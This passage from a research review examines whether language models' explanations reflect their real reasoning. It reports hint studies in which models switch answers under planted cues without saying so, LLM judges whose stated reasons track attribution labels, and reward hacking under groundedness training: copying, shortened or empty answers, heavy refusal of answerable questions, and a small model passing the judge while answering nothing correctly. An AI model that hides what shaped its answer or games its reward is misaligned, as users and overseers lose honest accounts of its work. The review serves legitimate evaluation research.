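A model may also use the evidence but keep its answer after an edit because the remaining text still supports it. In another of their tests, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models' answers changed at most 22% of the time. But the text around the name stayed the same, so a model that had read it carefully had no reason to change its answer. Abbas and colleagues had the same problem when they first edited the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the right year in the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and leaving the titles unedited roughly doubled the share of answers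 that seemed to come from memory.

Altered inputs also differ from normal ones. Qwen2.5-7B fell back on memory 4.6% of the time when a date was changed by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% of the time when it was changed by 120 to 200 years, so the rate partly reflects how implausible the edit is. Qwen2.5-14B often disputed the altered passage, and 140 of its answers did so while giving both the passage's number and the model's own. The 13.3% in the table counts these as answers from the passages, and excluding them would raise it to 20%. Even when the answer changes to match the altered passage, this shows only that the model follows the source when it conflicts with the model's memory. In the original run the two agreed, so the model may have answered without using the source.

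### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Hint experiments add a cue that should not count as a reason for the answer and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models cues such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the answer was always (A). As Parcalabescu and Frank describe the test, an explanation fails if the cue changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention it. They object that a model may not recognise a pattern like "always (A)", in which case it can hardly report it.

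Groundedness scores don't detect such influences and can even be lower when an explanation mentions them. If the drug-trial prompt added that an expert considers the claim refuted, an explanation that mentioned the expert could get a lower entailment score, because the expert isn't in the trial report.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the wrong answer that a written hint pointed to, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

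DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit and his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and the model may also have changed. The method of classifying the responses matters too:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword rules and a panel of judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
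| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| It appears in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint is the most acknowledged when scored by the keyword rules and the second least acknowledged when scored by Claude. This is probably because the keyword rules accept any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The disagreement makes it risky to say which influences models hide. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints from an authority more often than metadata hints (71.8% against 40.0%), which agrees with the keyword results but not with Claude's.

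When a hint influences a model's answer, the model often acknowledges it in the reasoning trace but not in the answer that users see. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, reports that reading only the answer misses more than half of the influenced cases, and that 11.8% contain no acknowledgement in either the trace or the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted hints in the trace. The planted thoughts changed the models' answers, but the models seldom disclosed them. Qwen3-235B disclosed 17.9% of the more extreme planted thoughts.

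Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving out a hint can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful, since a short text can't list everything that affected a model's computation. They replaced entire explanations that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the written reasoning had some effect even though it never mentioned the hint.

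Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many explanations per question and found that Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach that figure, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89, and a reader normally gets only one explanation. For metadata and visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

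These experiments mostly use exam questions with no source document, so their rates don't carry over directly to verdicts based on evidence.

### The judge's own reasons

LLM judges also explain their ratings, and those explanations may be rationalisations too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the judges compared two paraphrased summaries by the same language model, so neither was meant to be better. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to older software.

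When the judges first saw the wrong labels and then the correct ones, they changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Having them reason through a list of criteria made almost no difference (76% to 82%). In a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference, the judge writes notes with quotations for each criterion, can't edit them afterwards, and must base its scores on the notes alone. This reduced the rate to between 5% and 22%.

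The first figure is less dramatic than it looks, because two arbitrary choices between equally good texts would differ half the time, and the judges almost never called a tie without a special procedure. Asking a judge to decide again with unchanged labels would have shown how much of the effect came from being asked twice, but none of the five conditions did this.

To study the explanations separately, Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases where the verdict stayed the same. The wording matched the labels in about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's and at most 10% of the other three judges'. They also report that explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the old and new explanations would be close to opposite in meaning, which is hard to believe when the verdict hadn't changed. The same measure was between 0.14 and 0.18 in a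 later test that padded one summary with redundant text, so the larger figures are probably an error or a different statistic.

The judges were small models and were not rating groundedness, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the size of the effect in current judges is unknown. It is still unsafe to treat a judge's analysis as a record of how it reached its rating. Checks such as VERDI's are still useful, because a quotation that isn't in the source is a warning sign regardless of why the judge wrote it.

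### When the route to the verdict matters

Whether the model used the evidence it cites may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a verdict is right. Abbas and colleagues distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which points to a source that supports a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which points to the source that produced it. A passage seems able to confirm a claim it didn't produce, although they argue that it can't. A reader who finds "No one over 75 took part" in the trial report has a good reason to reject the claim as unsupported, however the model came to cite it. Mathematicians often believe a theorem before they can prove it, and this doesn't weaken the proof. If a model remembers a fact and the source independently confirms it, the reader arguably has better evidence than the source alone would give.

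The reply is strongest when the reader can check the whole argument against the whole source. It is weaker when the explanation cites only parts of a long document, because a model that has already reached a verdict may cite the passages that support it and leave out the rest, and checking the cited sentences won't reveal the omission.

It fails when people use an explanation to predict what the model will do next. The model that relied on drug clearance gave a correct verdict and a sound reason for this trial, but it might also reject a trial in which everyone was over 75. A pharmacist checking one verdict can mostly ignore that risk, but a company that runs the model on thousands of reports nobody will read needs to test the model on altered evidence as well as score its explanations.

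## What happens when models are trained on these scores

A score can agree well with human labels on ordinary explanations and still be a bad target for training. Training pushes a model towards whatever raises the score, including kinds of text that were rare in the benchmarks. When a score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not, researchers call it *reward hacking*.

Most of the training runs below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several responses to one prompt, and a program computes a reward for each. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

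advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the reward is the mean entailment score and a group contains two responses to the drug-trial claim: the five-sentence explanation, which scored 0.49, and S1 alone, "The trial enrolled 240 adults", which scored 0.98. The group's mean is 0.735 and its standard deviation is 0.245, so the explanation gets an advantage of −1 and S1 alone gets +1. Training then makes S1 alone more likely, even though it is useless as a response, and makes every sentence of the good explanation less likely, including S3, which contains the deciding evidence.

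### Copying, shortening and refusing

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that real training runs go much the same way. Their models answered questions from retrieved passages, and the reward was the share of sentences that Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted as supported. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers given |
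|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

An "empty" sentence is one that MiniCheck would rate as supported given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

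Copying raises the score because a copied sentence is almost always supported. In human labels on RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences are unsupported, compared with 12.2% of those that models wrote themselves. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and *s*_c and *s*_a are the support rates of copied and self-written ones, then

reward = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

With the RAGTruth figures, increasing the share of copied sentences from 40% to 80% raises the reward from 91.9% to 96.0%, even though the model's own sentences are no more reliable.

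Shortening an answer can raise its score because the model can drop the sentences most likely to fail. The incentive to shorten would be even stronger under the minimum rule, where an extra sentence can lower the score but never raise it. Empty sentences and refusals can score well because they contain little that the verifier could reject. In the last row of the table, nearly two-thirds of the answers are refusals, yet the average reward is 92%. Even if every other answer scored 100%, the refusals would have averaged about 88%.

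Each penalty prevented one way of gaming the score but created another. An LLM judge that checks claims one by one and ignores omissions could probably be gamed in the same ways.

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a similar problem in reasoning traces. Its method gives each sentence +1 if HHEM-2.1, a small consistency classifier, finds it faithful to the source, and −1 otherwise. Models learned to write correct steps that added no information. Under this rule, each rewording of S1 would get another +1. The method therefore also penalizes low information gain, measured by comparing each sentence with the most similar one before it.

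### Credit for the model's own sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a reward that gives a sentence credit only if it is not mostly copied, MiniCheck does not rate it as supported by the question alone, and the passages support it. The credit is 1 − ln *p* / ln κ, where *p* is MiniCheck's probability of support and κ is the threshold for acceptance. If κ is 0.5, a sentence with *p* = 0.7 gets a credit of 0.49, and one with *p* = 0.95 gets 0.93.

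They also compare each sentence with every other sentence in the group, instead of comparing whole answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so it hardly separates good sentences from bad ones. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, it raised the probability of 75.5% of the grounded ones and 72.0% of the copied ones.

The researchers tested the new reward on four models and five sets of questions. At the median, the share of self-written sentences without support fell by 38%, as judged by Gemma-4-31B, which was not used in training. Human annotators confirmed the drop. The number of supported self-written sentences per answer rose by 46%, though the verifier for that figure was another MiniCheck model, related to the one used for the reward.

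Two LLM judges compared whole answers and rated the trained model's about equal to the untrained model's. This compares well with the other training methods, none of which produced answers that the judges preferred to the untrained model's. Still, the answers became more reliable but not better overall.

This reward would need to change for explanations of verdicts. A model that quoted "No one over 75 took part" would get no reward for it, although that is the sentence a reader most needs to see.

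### Rewarding correct answers as well

Another way to discourage empty responses is to reward correct answers alongside groundedness. Three systems do this: VERITAS, from Zhou and colleagues; FaithRL, which Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, describe (the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* has the same name); and CRAFT, the subject of Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*

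| System | Judge behind the reward | Judge in the final evaluation | Human check of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned to imitate Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The same model | One author labelled 100 traces from before the training |
| FaithRL | Llama 3.3 70B | The same model | None reported |
| CRAFT | Qwen3-30B-A3B | The same model | Two annotators labelled 500 traces from the trained model |

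If a judge consistently misses some kind of error, a model trained on its scores can learn to make that error, and an evaluation with the same judge will count the result as an improvement. None of the three systems has the kind of outside judge that Pham and colleagues used. Answer accuracy is safer evidence because it depends on reference answers.

### VERITAS

VERITAS trains Qwen2.5-7B to search and reason before it answers. The reward is 1 for an exactly correct answer, plus 0.05 times the judge's score for whether the reasoning considers the retrieved text. (Other versions add a small reward for stating the answer in the reasoning.) Zhou and colleagues left the second part out for the first pass through the data and then phased it in. These are averages over seven sets of questions:

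| Training | Groundedness of the reasoning | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.608 | 0.431 |
| Groundedness reward phased in | 0.697 | 0.447 |
| Groundedness reward from the start | 0.766 | 0.433 |

They call the last row reward hacking, which would mean the judge was accepting reasoning that didn't really use the text, but nobody checked this. The row would look the same if the reasoning had become better grounded and the answers somewhat less accurate. The drop in accuracy is also small, since 0.433 is slightly above the result without any groundedness reward.

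The results on individual question sets also show little sign of hacking. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, starting the reward early gave much higher groundedness than phasing it in (0.595 against 0.354) and slightly higher accuracy (0.429 against 0.423). More than half of the gap in average accuracy comes from a difference of seven answers on Bamboogle, which has 125 questions. Three repeat runs with the phased-in reward scored between 0.442 and 0.446, so the gap is probably not all chance, but the paper reports only one run with the early reward.

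Zhou and colleagues also suggest that an early reward limits exploration. Their training curves fit this, because the model with the early reward stayed closer to its starting point and its outputs varied less. Limited exploration could lower accuracy even if the model didn't hack the reward.

An independent judge could help settle the question. The researchers used one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they say avoids circularity, but only on agents that other teams had trained.

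### FaithRL

FaithRL's answer reward depends on the model's accuracy before training. If the model originally answered a share *x* of questions correctly and a share *y* wrongly, then during training a correct answer gets +*y*, a wrong one gets −*x*, and refusing an answerable question gets 0. Refusing an unanswerable question counts as correct. Llama 3.1 8B started at about 54% correct and 33% wrong on MuSiQue. At those rates, answering beats refusing only if the model has more than about a 62% chance of being right, since *x* / (*x* + *y*) = 0.54 / 0.87.

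The judge then checks whether each sentence of the reasoning is supported. Training reinforces only the supported sentences in responses with a positive advantage, and penalises only the unsupported sentences in the others. The judge is prompted to reject plans, restatements and anything else without new information, which should prevent the kind of filler that appeared in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*.

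The judge compares each sentence with a short list of the facts needed for the answer, such as "Freddie Mercury died in year 1991", rather than with the whole source. A sentence can therefore be grounded in the source and still fail because its fact isn't on the list. The method also needs training data that comes with such lists.

The share of supported sentences rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during Qwen2.5-7B's training. It barely changed with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only correct answers. The effect on answers is more mixed. The percentages below are averages over three question sets, calculated from the detailed results.

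| Model and training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: wrong | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 80.2 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FaithRL | 77.0 | 11.3 | 11.8 | 91.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 78.2 | 16.2 | 5.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 70.7 | 8.7 | 20.7 | 94.1 |

Gui and colleagues report that FaithRL raised Llama's overall correctness from 80.7% to 84.3%. All of that gain comes from unanswerable questions. On answerable ones, both models gave fewer correct answers and refused much more often than with GRPO. That trade-off may suit a pharmacist, but it is partly the "saying less" that Pham and colleagues warn about.

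Most of the drop in wrong answers comes from the answer reward. For Qwen, that reward alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%. Adding the sentence checks cut them further, to 7.3%, and raised correct answers from 79.8% to 82.4%. FaithRL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside its training data, by 86.9% to 72.3%.

Scoring on unanswerable questions can penalize a grounded answer. The researchers made some questions unanswerable by removing a document. One question was where Henri Christophe and other slaves held the uprising that founded a free state. The GRPO model answered Haiti, which the remaining documents support. This counted as a hallucination because the removed document named Saint-Domingue. FaithRL's model wrote that the uprising clearly took place in Haiti, then answered "I don't know" and got full credit.

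Nobody measured copying, but one sample output quotes a three-sentence description of an album in full twice. A single example can't show that training caused this, though the sentence checks don't discourage quotation when the quoted fact is on the list.

### CRAFT

CRAFT makes a model write a plan, a list of the documents it will cite, its reasoning and its answer, in that order. The reward has four equally weighted parts, for following the format, citing the right documents, answering correctly and satisfying the judge. The judge answers four yes-or-no questions:

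1. Does the reasoning follow the plan?
2. Does it cite only documents on the list?
3. Does it lead to the answer?
4. Do the cited documents support its claims?

The reward uses the share of these checks that pass, while the final evaluation uses one overall verdict from the same judge. Each cell below gives two percentages for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that are exactly correct and then the judge's pass rate.

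| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| All rewards except the judge's | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| All four rewards | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

So training on the judge's score did not hurt accuracy, which answers the question in the paper's title. But it added only about two points to each measure. Nearly all the improvement came from rewards that a program can compute without a judge, by comparing the answer and citations with known correct ones.

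CRAFT has the best human check of the three because the annotators read traces from the trained model, where any gaming would appear. The judge found that the cited documents supported the claims in 80% of the traces, and the annotators found this in 78%, so training had not inflated that score much. However, the annotators failed 108 traces on this criterion, and the judge passed 25 of them. The annotators labelled no traces from the untrained model, so the size of the improvement still depends on the judge's ratings.

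The results for the smallest models are more worrying. With a format that has only reasoning and an answer, the 0.5-billion-parameter model passed the judge 5% to 14% of the time before training and 85% to 92% of the time after, but its exact-match accuracy after training was 0% on all three question sets. The same thing happened with a format that includes citations. When trained to give answers alone, the model got 24% to 37% of the questions right, so its small size alone does not explain the 0% accuracy.

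Liu and colleagues say that this model learned the format without learning to answer, but following a format shouldn't be enough to earn a high groundedness rating. The traces may have been grounded in the evidence but useless for answering the question, or the judge may have rated nonsense as grounded because it followed the format. The paper shows none of the traces, and the human check covered only the 7-billion-parameter model.
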